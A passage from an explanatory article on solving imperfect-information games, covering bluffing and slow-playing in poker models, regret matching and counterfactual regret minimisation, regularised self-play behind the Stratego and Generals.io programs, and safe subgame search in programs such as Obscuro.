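In *Kuhn Poker Description*, a worked example for game-solving software, Alice always bets with the king and never with the jack, so Bob folds his queen to every bet. Without bluffs, Alice still averages −1 point with a jack and −1/3 with a queen, but her average with a king falls from 7/6 to 1. This lowers her overall average from −1/18 to −1/9.

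The effect is larger with bigger bets. Suppose the pot and the bet are both 1, and Alice has the best hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. If she never bluffs, Bob always folds and she wins the pot half the time, for an average of ½. If she bluffs with half her worthless hands, he has to call half the time. She then averages 1 + ½ × 1 = 1½ with her strong hands and still averages 0 with her worthless ones, so her overall average rises to ¾.

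This works if Bob expects her to bluff sometimes, even if he has never caught her bluffing. If he mistakenly thinks she never bluffs, he will fold too much, and the bluffs themselves will make money. If he calls too often, each bluff will lose money but her strong bets will earn more.

### Slow-playing

Slow-playing, which Kuhn called "underbidding", means checking a strong hand to tempt the opponent into betting. In his game, Alice slow-plays whenever she checks a king. Betting the king earns her extra money when an opponent with a queen calls, and checking it earns her extra money when an opponent with a jack bluffs. At equilibrium these gains are equal on average, so slow-playing earns Alice nothing extra from the king itself, just as bluffing earns her nothing extra from the card she bluffs with.

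Checking kings helps Alice when she holds a queen. If she bets every king, Bob knows when she checks that she doesn't have one. She then has to call with two-thirds of her queens to keep him from bluffing with every jack. If she checks every king, bluffing is riskier for Bob, and she needs to call with only one-third of her queens. If she bets every king but still calls with only one-third of her queens, Bob will bluff with every jack, and her average loss with a queen will double from 1/3 to 2/3.

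Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. Alice can choose freely between betting and slow-playing her king only when the bet equals the ante. She should bet every king if the bet is smaller, and check every king and never bluff if it is larger. If the ante is 1 and the bet is ½, Bob calls with a queen 60% of the time and bluffs with a jack 20% of the time, so Alice earns more by betting her king. If the bet is 1½, he calls with one queen in seven but bluffs with three jacks in seven, so she earns more by checking her king and letting him bluff. When the bet reaches 2, the size of the pot, Alice is no longer at a disadvantage and the game is worth 0.

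Bluffing and slow-playing also occur in bigger games. With ten equally likely cards and a pot-sized bet, Ganzfried and Chiswick found an equilibrium in which the first player always bets a nine, bluffs with a two half the time and checks every other card, including the ten. Both also occur in equilibria of a three-player version of Kuhn's game, according to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026).

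### Which hands should bluff?

In Kuhn's game, the jack is the only card that makes sense as a bluff. With more cards, a player also has to choose which weak hands to bet. Borel and von Neumann studied this by replacing cards with numbers. Each player gets a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the higher number wins. Alice can make one bet of a fixed size, and Bob can call or fold. If Alice doesn't bet, she has to fold in Borel's model but can check and compare hands in von Neumann's.

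Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve both. With antes of 1 and a pot-sized bet of 2, the solutions are:

| | Borel | von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| Alice bets | above 1/4 | below 1/9 and above 7/9 |
| Bob calls | above 1/2 | above 5/9 |
| Alice's average result | −1/4 | 1/9 |

Three indifference conditions produce von Neumann's numbers. Alice bluffs with hands below s and bets strong hands above t, while Bob calls with hands above u. For Bob to be indifferent at u, Alice must bluff once for every two strong bets, so s = (1 − t)/2. For Alice to be indifferent at t, she must beat exactly half of the hands that call, so t is halfway between u and 1. For her to be indifferent at s, a bluff must be worth as much as checking, which wins the pot of 2 with probability s. That gives 2u − 2(1 − u) = 2s, or u = (1 + s)/2. Together, these conditions give s = 1/9,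 t = 7/9 and u = 5/9.

A third of Alice's bets are bluffs, as the general formula requires, but Bob calls only 4/9 of the time instead of half. The hand at the edge of her bluffing range would win one showdown in nine if she checked, so bluffing with it has to be slightly profitable to match checking.

Alice bluffs with her very worst hands and checks the middling ones because she gives up less by betting the worst hands. Bob calls only with hands above 5/9, so any weaker hand she bets loses if he calls. If she checks, however, a hand of 0.5 wins half its showdowns, while a hand of 0.05 wins almost none.

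In Borel's model, weak hands can't win a showdown by checking, so this reason doesn't apply. Against perfect play, she can bluff with any half of the hands below ½. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend the best half, from ¼ to ½, because those hands can win if Bob calls with a hand that is too weak.

Von Neumann's Alice never randomises. She always bets with a hand of 0.05 and always checks with 0.5. Bob can't predict her because he can't see her hand, which provides the randomness, as the private bonus did in Harsanyi's theorem. According to Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, this depends on her having a single bet size. When she can choose among many sizes, von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists. Norman gives a solution in which Alice randomises whether to bluff with low hands.

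If the players fix the bet size in advance, Alice does best with a pot-sized bet, which gives her an advantage of 1/9. A half-pot or double-pot bet gives her 1/10. In *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026), she chooses the size after seeing her hand, between a lower and an upper limit. Raising the upper limit never hurts her overall, but it can make particular hands worth less, because Bob adjusts his calls to the larger bets she could now make.

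Slow-playing has no use in von Neumann's model, since Bob can't bet after a check. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy let him do so in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*. With pot-sized bets, Alice earns the same against perfect play whether she bets all her hands above 5/6 or checks those and bets the ones between 2/3 and 5/6. She should slow-play her best hands if Bob's bets are larger than hers, and bet them if his are smaller. When the sizes are equal, Ferguson and colleagues favour betting the best hands, because a slightly timid Bob will sometimes check a hand he should have bet, and Alice then wins only the antes if she slow-played.

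## How does a program find the right probabilities in a large game?

Kuhn's three-card game reduces to five unknown probabilities, few enough to solve for in a page of algebra. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, too many to write out an indifference condition for each. Programs instead start with bad probabilities and improve them by playing against themselves. But the opponent in these practice games keeps changing too, and an obvious rule for improving the probabilities can cycle forever.

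### Regret matching

In 2000 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a rule called regret matching, which needs only a running total of regret for each move. Neller and Lanctot explain it in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013) with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. Alice plays rock, Bob plays paper, and she loses $1. Paper would have drawn, which is $1 better, so her regret for paper is 1. Scissors would have won, which is $2 better, so her regret for scissors is 2. Her regret for rock is 0. She picks her next move at random in proportion to these regrets, so she plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

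Suppose she draws scissors and Bob plays rock. This time her regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. She adds them to the old ones and continues in the same way:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Total regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Alice's next mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
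| 4 | paper | rock | 2, 3, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

A move with a negative total gets probability 0, and if no total is positive, she picks each move with equal probability. After round 3 her mix happens to match the equilibrium, but a single win changes it again.

Neller and Lanctot warn that this is a poor way to play against someone who knows the method. Bob could do the same sums, see which move Alice favours and beat her before her updated regrets change her play. The rule is useful for working out a strategy in private. Two copies of the program play each other many times, and the program then returns the average of all the mixes it has used.

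The average behaves much better than the latest mix. Suppose both copies start with rock and, to keep luck out of it, calculate their regrets from each other's probabilities instead of from single throws. Both copies then always have the same mix:

| Round | Latest mix (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response to it earns | Average mix so far | Best response to it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63, 0, 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23, 0.28, 0.49 | 0.22 |
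| 20 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.41, 0.34, 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.27, 0.39, 0.34 | 0.12 |

The copies move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each cycle takes longer than the last. In round 30, an opponent who knew the latest mix would win every time. But the average mix gets closer to one third for each move.

In a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies are hard to exploit because both players' regrets are small. Suppose Alice has earned v per round, and no fixed strategy would have earned her more than v + ε. Then no strategy earns her more than v + ε against Bob's average strategy. If Bob's regret is equally small, Alice's average strategy earns her at least v − ε whatever he plays. When both use their average strategies, Alice therefore earns between v − ε and v + ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. If the regrets shrink towards zero,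 the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

The program learns different probabilities against an opponent who never changes strategy. In Neller and Lanctot's example, the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. The program's average strategy then approaches "always paper", which wins an average of 0.1 per game against this opponent but which anyone could beat by playing scissors.

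### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In a game with several moves, Alice could in principle keep one regret for each complete plan. But each information set multiplies the number of plans, so the list soon becomes too long to store. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed that keeping separate regrets at each information set is enough. Its method, counterfactual regret minimisation or CFR, runs regret matching at all of them at once.

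The regrets need the right weights. For a move a at information set I, the counterfactual value is

v(I, a) = the sum, over all positions h in I, of π(h) × u(h, a).

Here u(h, a) is the player's expected result after choosing a at position h, if both players then follow their current strategies. The weight π(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to h, assuming the player always makes the moves that lead there. If the weight also included the probability of the player's own moves, a player who had stopped visiting part of the game would stop learning what to do there.

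Let v(I) be the average of v(I, a) over the player's current mix. The regret for action a is v(I, a) − v(I), and the program adds it to a total R(I, a). In the next round, the probability of action a is R(I, a) divided by the sum of the positive totals at I. As before, negative totals count as zero, and the player chooses each action with equal probability if no total is positive.

The game with red and black cards is small enough to work through by hand. In round 1, Alice and Bob toss a coin for every decision. When Alice bets, her card could be red or black, and each possibility has weight ½ × ½ = ¼. If Bob calls, he loses 2 if the card is red and wins 2 if it is black, so calling has a counterfactual value of 0. If he folds, he loses 1 in both cases, so folding has a value of −½. His even mix of the two is worth −¼, so his regret is ¼ for calling and −¼ for folding, and in round 2 he always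 calls.

Alice's bluffs did well in round 1, because Bob folded half the time. In round 2 she therefore bets every black card, just as Bob begins to call everything. Her totals for black become 1/8 for betting and 3/8 for passing, so in round 3 she bluffs a quarter of the time. In round 4 she stops bluffing altogether. Bob doesn't start folding until round 7, when he folds 60% of the time. The averages settle towards the equilibrium, in which Alice bluffs with a third of her black cards. (When CFR averages the mixes at an information set, it gives each round a weight equal to the probability that the player's own moves led there.)

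Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. After T rounds, this gives the bound

average regret ≤ Δ × n × √m / √T,

where Δ is the gap between the player's best and worst possible results, n is the number of the player's information sets and m is the largest number of moves at any of them. For Alice, Δ is 4 and both n and m are 2, so 1.28 million rounds are enough to guarantee a regret of 0.01. Halving the regret takes four times as many rounds. The bound is very cautious, however. In the rock-paper-scissors example it allows a regret of 0.63 after 30 rounds, when the true figure was 0.12.

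In the same paper, the method also converged much faster on poker than the bound guaranteed. Zinkevich and colleagues shrank limit hold'em by sorting hands of similar strength into ten groups in each betting round, which left 57 million information sets. They then ran two billion iterations in under 14 days on four processors. In the shrunken game, a best response could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure doesn't cover the full game, where an opponent could exploit differences between hands that the program treated as the same.

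CFR and its descendants went on to dominate poker, as Fan and Farina (2026) recount in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In 2015 a faster variant produced Cepheus, which essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. In 2017 DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at the no-limit version, where players choose the size of their bets. In 2019 Pluribus played six-player poker at a superhuman level, although the equilibrium guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games.

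### Why ordinary self-play goes round in circles

A hold'em player can hold 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for a table of regrets to cover. For games of this size, programmers use a neural network that takes in what a player can see and gives a probability for each move. The network plays itself, and after each batch of games a procedure called a policy gradient adjusts it so that moves that did better than expected become more likely. This approach, called reinforcement learning, works extremely well in games without hidden information, such as chess and Go.

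Matching pennies shows what goes wrong when information is hidden. Let a be the amount by which Alice's probability of heads exceeds ½, and b the same for Bob. Her average gain is 4ab. If each player takes a small step of size η in the direction that helps, then

a becomes a + 4ηb, and b becomes b − 4ηa.

At equilibrium, a and b are both 0. Squaring and adding the updated values shows that each update multiplies a² + b² by 1 + 16η². With a step of 1/40, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% with each update. Alice moves towards heads because Bob favours heads, Bob moves away from heads because she now favours it, and their probabilities circle outwards until they reach 0 or 1. With smaller steps, the probabilities still spiral outwards, but more slowly.

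Regret matching's strategies also cycle, but their average approaches the right probabilities. This average is easy to compute when the strategy is stored in a table. With a neural network, a program would have to keep all the earlier versions or train another network to imitate their mixture.

### A penalty for being predictable

The alternative is to stop the circling. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning…*, did this with an update they named magnetic mirror descent. Each new strategy maximises

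expected value − α × (distance from the magnet) − (1/η) × (distance from the current strategy).

The "magnet" is a fixed strategy, usually one that picks every move with equal probability. The distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger α keeps play more random. This is a form of regularisation, which means using penalties to restrain what a program learns. A smaller η makes each update smaller. If two moves are equally good and α × η is 0.1, a single update turns a 90–10 mix into about 88–12.

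In matching pennies, the version that uses squared distances has the simplest arithmetic. The new a is (a + 4ηb)/(1 + αη), and the new b is (b − 4ηa)/(1 + αη), so each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 + 16η²)/(1 + αη)². With the same step of 1/40 and α = 0.4, this factor is 1.01/1.0201, or about 0.99, so the squared distance now shrinks by about 1% per update instead of growing by 1%.

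Sokota and colleagues proved that the strategies converge if the step size η is at most α/L², where L measures how sharply the payoffs respond to a change of strategy. In this game L is 4, so when α is 0.4, convergence is guaranteed for η up to 1/40.

The penalty also changes the strategies the players settle on. In the uneven game of pennies, where Alice should show heads 40% of the time, a squared-distance penalty with α = 4 makes her show heads 49% of the time. With α = 0.4 it is 41%, and with α = 0.04 it is 40.1%. A program can therefore start with a strong penalty, which permits large steps and fast progress, and then weaken it to get closer to the true equilibrium. As it weakens the penalty, it must also shorten the steps, or the strategies will start circling again.

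The proof of convergence doesn't cover a neural network that updates its probabilities at each information set separately. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, came closer to the methods used in practice by giving the first proof that a policy-gradient method approaches a regularised equilibrium in self-play. The guarantee applies to the best strategy found during the run, which may not be the last.

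For years, most researchers assumed that ordinary policy gradients could not handle hidden information, and built neural versions of older game-theoretic methods. One of these is fictitious play, in which each new strategy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested the assumption on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, including liar's dice and a form of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. In more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods did not beat ordinary policy gradients with a well-tuned penalty. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons used too little randomness because programmers had copied settings from single-player problems.

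### Ataraxos

Stratego was the obvious test for this approach. Players move pieces across a board to capture the enemy flag, and they learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. DeepMind's program DeepNash, published in 2022, played well, winning 19 games and losing 9 in demonstrations at the 2023 world championship, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

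Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built Ataraxos from two networks that learn together by self-play, one for arranging the pieces and one for moving them. A penalty pulls the moving network towards choosing a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for that piece. The penalty and the size of the updates both shrink during training. A third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are so that the program can search ahead before each move.

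Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Strong players seldom win by such margins, because good play in Stratego involves a lot of chance. Niemeijer also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness over three weeks and use it repeatedly, with a $100 bonus for every win. The series therefore tested exploitability as well as strength, but only roughly, since nobody can compute a best response in a game this large, and a human may miss a flaw that another program would find.

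In Barrage, a shorter Stratego variant with eight pieces a side, the network won a 50-game series against each of three top players even without search, though it beat Niemeijer by only 26 to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

Training the Stratego program Ataraxos took 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week and four more for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Part of the difference is due to faster software, but Ataraxos also needed far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

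Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too slowly left the program's play underdeveloped. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its choices became nearly predictable. It then had little left to learn from, and its play was often easy to exploit. A network that always makes the same move gets no more data on how the alternatives would do, and its training opponent, a copy of itself, adapts to that move.

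Human players who faced Ataraxos said its pieces were hard to read and that its arrangements followed fewer patterns than theirs. In some situations it bluffed less than people do, and in others it tried bluffs they considered far too risky.

### The Generals.io agent

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result with an even simpler method. Generals.io is an online war game played on a grid. Each player sees only their own territory and the squares next to it. Both sides move at the same time every half second, and the first to capture the other's general wins. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has, so players can partly infer what is happening out of sight.

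The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, always playing against its current self. It saw no human games and got no reward except the final win or loss. An entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities over several moves, kept its play random. Straka and colleagues relied on the clipping in PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, instead of the penalty on distance from the previous strategy. Clipping limits how far one update can change a move's probability.

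A program that starts by playing at random almost never finds the enemy general, so it has little to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started the two generals 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the gap in stages until it was 17 or more, as in the real game.

By 20 September 2026, the agent had a record of 189–67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and 32–18 against the other top-rated human. The second record is weaker evidence, since an equally skilled player would do at least that well about 3% of the time. The agent also came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public ladder, where it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games.

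### Which ingredients matter?

Both teams removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Sokota and colleagues found that Ataraxos became clearly weaker without the gradual reduction of either the penalty or the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. Straka and colleagues compared three schedules with differently shaped curves for Generals.io and got agents of about equal strength. They suspect that the range matters more than the shape, but with one run per schedule, they could have missed a moderate difference. Their result is compatible with the Ataraxos finding, because all three schedules reduced both settings over time.

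Averaging also helped here. Straka and colleagues kept a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates and used that version for real games. From the 4,000th update on, it beat the latest network at every checkpoint of three large runs, by an average of 65 Elo rating points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. The lead had fallen to 32 points by the end. In Ataraxos, the averaged network was as good as the latest one or better, and varied less between runs. The CFR proof doesn't explain the gain, because it covers averaging strategies, not parameters. Straka and colleagues guess that the average retains some skill against older opponents that the current network no longer meets.

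Both teams also saved time by discarding most of their training data, keeping only the positions where the chosen move turned out much better or much worse than expected. The Generals.io agent trained on a quarter of its positions, which let it complete twice as many rounds of training in a day. It learned no more from each game than before, whereas Ataraxos learned more per game and ended up stronger. Sokota and colleagues say this needs further study.

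Hand-made rewards for intermediate goals seem to matter less. An earlier Generals.io program relied on them, and in a small comparison they added about 150 Elo points after one day of training. After two days the advantage had fallen to 90 points, and the final agent did not use them.

Fan and Farina found that random play adds noise to training. A training program judges a move partly by what happened afterwards, which includes the luck of later random choices. This noise fades in chess as the program settles on its best moves, but it persists in games with hidden information because good players keep randomising. If Alice shows heads and Bob shows each side half the time, heads is worth 0 to her on average, but she scores 1 or −1 in any single game. To reduce the noise, Fan and Farina trained a network to estimate the value of every possible later move, and averaged over those moves instead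 of using the one that was played. This cut exploitability by more than 15% in three test games and required about 5% more computation.

In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) started some practice games from recorded mid-game positions so that the program reached the interesting decisions sooner. The program learned long games better within the same budget, but this method can shift the equilibrium. For example, if the recordings in the red and black card game came from someone who bet on every card, Bob would face red and black equally often after a bet. He would learn to call every time, although only a quarter of a good player's bets are bluffs. Lanier and colleagues reduced this bias by giving the network a signal that showed whether each practice game had begun at the real start. For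 actual play, they set the signal to "real start".

It is also unclear which strategy is the best target for the penalty. Lanier and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Maidment and others in which pulling the network towards a running average of itself gave lower exploitability in several games than pulling it towards uniformly random play. Straka and colleagues tried several hand-written strategies as targets and found them no better than the plain entropy bonus.

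## Why can a program not simply search for the best move?

A chess program does most of its computation during the game. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on as deep as time allows. Then it scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming each side chooses its best move at every step. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) note in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote such a program in 1948. The method works because the value of a chess position doesn't depend on what the players would have done in other positions.

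Searching for the best move does not work when cards are hidden. In the game with red and black cards, suppose Alice has red. Passing wins her 1 point. If she never bets on black, Bob folds to every bet, so betting also wins her 1. If she also bets on a third of her black cards, Bob calls two bets in three, and betting on red earns her an average of ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1 = 5/3. Betting on red therefore beats passing only if Alice sometimes bets on black too, but a search that starts from the red card does not include the black ones.

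Searching doesn't help Bob either. In equilibrium, he loses the same amount on average whether he calls or folds, so a search from his decision rates the two moves equally and could result in his always folding. Alice could then always bet and win 1 every time, instead of averaging ⅓. Bob calls two-thirds of the time to influence what Alice does before he moves, and a search that only looks forward can't account for that.

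*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every move scores 0 on average. A program that looks one move ahead, even with the correct values, therefore calculates the same value, 0, for all three moves and cannot work out the 40–40–20 mix.

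One solution is to make the players' beliefs part of the position. In an imagined card game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with every card they might hold, and the referee picks the move at random using the probabilities for the card they actually hold. Everyone can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card. The public moves and these probabilities together form a position with a definite value, so a program can search such positions much as it would search chess positions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of Kuhn's game, where the position after a check consists of the word "check" and two lists of three probabilities.

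Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, used this method to beat a top professional at two-player no-limit hold'em. But the lists of probabilities get long. Even when each player holds only one card from a full deck, it takes 104 probabilities to describe a position and 156 to describe a move.

### Guessing the hidden cards

A method that needs less computation is to deal the unseen cards at random, search each deal as if all the cards were face up, and choose the move with the best average result. Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, a study of bridge, showed that this must lead to bad choices for two separate reasons, neither of which goes away when the program samples more deals.

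*Strategy fusion* is the error of planning to act differently in positions that the player cannot tell apart. Suppose a card lies face down, equally likely to be red or black. Alice can take 1 point and stop, or name the colour, winning 2 points if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong.

| | Card is red | Card is black | Average found by the search | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
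| Name the colour | 2, by saying "red" | 2, by saying "black" | 2 | 0 |

When the program deals a red card, its search finds that Alice can win 2 by saying "red", and when it deals a black card, that she can win 2 by saying "black". The average is 2, so the program rejects the certain point. But Alice has to give the same answer whichever card is there, and either answer averages 0. The program would also reject giving up half a point to look at the card, because in every deal it searches Alice already knows the colour. Looking would actually raise her true average to 1½.

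The error leads to a bad move only if a safe alternative is really better, as Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) point out in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*. If Alice lost a point by stopping, the program would still overestimate the value of guessing, but guessing would be correct. A common remedy, described in *MAPLE* (2026), is to build a single search tree from information sets instead of a separate tree for each deal. The program then has to choose one move for all the positions that the player can't tell apart.

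*Non-locality* means that the right move can depend on distant parts of the game tree. Suppose now that Alice looks at the card without showing Bob. She can end the game, which wins her 2 points with red and loses her 2 with black, or she can let Bob name the colour for 1 point. If Bob gets to guess, he should say "black", because with red Alice would have ended the game. A program that deals red and black equally often and searches forward from Bob's guess rates the two answers equally, because its search leaves out the branch Bob needs to consider, where Alice ends the game.

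Despite both faults, programs that guess and search play some card games very well. Long and colleagues describe GIB, a bridge program from 1998 that reached roughly the level of human experts, although it used other techniques to correct some of the errors. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that guessing and searching found only 66% of the solutions to a large set of bridge problems. The paper's method, designed to avoid the errors, found over 95% and revealed five mistakes in the textbook that supplied the problems. However, textbook problems probably contain more traps than ordinary deals.

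In skat, a German card game for three, the errors matter little, at least near the end. For games still undecided with three tricks left, about 15% of the total, Long and colleagues estimated that guessing and searching loses about 11 tournament points over 180 deals compared with a solution by CFR, the regret-based method that poker programs use. Luck alone typically moves a player's score by several hundred points. Every trick in skat reveals cards, so there is soon little left to guess, whereas poker players keep their cards hidden until the end. In artificial games, the method did worst when the result nearly always still depended on the last move. The search then rates early moves as hardly mattering, since a player who can see everything can always win later.

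### Recalculating part of a game safely

In the last example, Bob only needed to work out how Alice would play. Often, though, her best play depends on what he will do. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses the example of a coin toss that only Alice sees. She can sell the coin, which gains her ½ a point if it landed heads and loses her ½ a point if it landed tails. Or she can play, in which case Bob guesses how the coin landed, and she loses 1 point if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong.

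Bob's best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Alice then averages ½ by playing with heads and −½ by playing with tails, the same as she gets by selling, so her overall average is 0. If the sale prices for heads and tails were swapped, Bob would have to guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing game itself would be the same.

In a large game, a program can prepare only a rough plan in advance, called a blueprint. When play reaches a part of the game, or subgame, the program recalculates it in more detail. Suppose that under the blueprint, Bob guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits a point the remaining quarter. The blueprint also includes a prediction that Alice will play three-quarters of the time when her coin is heads and half the time when it is tails.

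If Bob trusts this prediction, he puts the chance of heads at ¾ ÷ (¾ + ½) = 3/5 when Alice plays, so he always guesses heads. But Alice can then sell whenever the coin lands heads and play whenever it lands tails, for an average of ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. She could get at most ½ against the blueprint, so the recalculation has made Bob's strategy worse. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving.

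*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) describes a way to prevent it. Before the subgame starts, the program adds an imaginary choice for Alice. Whether the coin shows heads or tails, she may either continue or stop and collect the most she could have earned by continuing against the blueprint. That amount is 0 with heads and ½ with tails. If Bob always guessed heads, she would stop with heads and continue with tails to win 1. The program therefore has to look for a plan that gives her no reason to continue with either side.

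Under such a plan, reaching the subgame is worth no more to Alice than before, whichever side the coin shows. So she can't gain by changing her earlier moves, and Bob's whole strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. If the program solves the subgame only approximately, exploitability can rise, but only by a limited amount.

Many plans may pass this test. Here, Bob can guess heads anywhere from half to three-quarters of the time and never forfeit. A version called Maxmargin reduces Alice's prospects as evenly as possible, so Bob guesses heads five times in eight.

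| Bob's plan when Alice plays | Playing heads earns her | Playing tails earns her | Her best average in the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Unsafe: always heads | −1 | 1 | ¾ |
| Maxmargin: heads ⅝ of the time | −¼ | ¼ | ⅜ |
| Best: heads ¼ of the time | ½ | −½ | 0 |

The best plan fails the test because it raises the value of playing heads from 0 to ½. This does no harm, since Alice could have had ½ by selling. Brown and Sandholm therefore add whatever she gave up earlier to her imaginary stopping payment, which permits the best plan. If the program recalculates several subgames separately, it has to divide the added amount between them. These techniques were a key part of the poker program Libratus.

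The penalties used in self-play offer another kind of protection. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) proves that a penalty for moving away from a good blueprint limits how far a recalculation can change it. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, the penalty has strength η and the largest payoff is R, then recalculating the whole game leaves an exploitability of at most ε + R√(4ε/η). The bound can fail when the program recalculates only part of the game, so this method is not safe in the strict sense. But in Battleship, a program that recalculated during play won over 80% of its games against one that did not. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, uses a more cautious method, making only a single small update when it searches.

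### Obscuro

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their pieces can legally move. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the king.

Safe subgame solving normally starts from every situation consistent with the players' shared knowledge. In two-player hold'em, that means about 1.6 million pairs of hands. In Fog of War chess, a player may have a million positions to consider. The opponent would have a different list in each of them, and these lists add more positions, so the full set can exceed 10¹⁸. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each reached after two moves per side, that look unrelated but are connected by nine steps of "I think that you think".

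Their program, Obscuro, cuts this chain short. It keeps a list of every position that fits its observations, about 17,000 on average, and samples at most a few hundred of them. It combines these with the search tree saved from its previous turn. It drops a position from the tree if the opponent must know that Obscuro has ruled it out.

Obscuro then solves the tree and extends it at the same time. One process runs a fast variant of CFR on the current tree. Another adds new moves, with one side following its current strategy while the other also tries moves it has neglected. The two sides swap roles after each addition, so the tree grows mainly where one of the players might go. Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, scores the new positions. In five seconds the tree grows to about a million positions and reaches nearly eleven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves.

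Obscuro gives the opponent an imaginary choice to stop or continue, using the previous turn's calculation as its blueprint. But it drops some positions, which removes the safety guarantee. It also uses Stockfish to score positions at the edge of the search tree, and Stockfish scores them as if both players could see the whole board. The guessing method's error therefore remains at the edge, some way from the move that Obscuro has to choose.

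Because the tree represents what the opponent doesn't know, the program can bluff. In one game, Obscuro used an unprotected bishop to capture on a defended square. Black couldn't tell whether the white queen was behind the bishop, so recapturing would have risked a queen.

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program, which Zhang and Sandholm had published in 2021. Against people of varying strength, it won 97 of 100 completed games. It then beat the top-ranked player 16–4 over two days, though the player had a night to study the first ten games. Between two equally strong players, a margin that large, either way, would occur only about 1% of the time. All the games against people used the usual fast time limit for Fog of War chess, three minutes per player plus two seconds a move.

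*Field-Time Transformers* (2026) reports that a neural network trained for the game has since caught up with this kind of search. Against a reimplementation of Obscuro's method, the network scored 87.4% when the search tree had 1,000 positions and 64.8% when it had 100,000. Against a tree of a million positions, about the size Obscuro builds in five seconds, it reached an even score partway through training and finished slightly ahead.

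### Why less randomness can help

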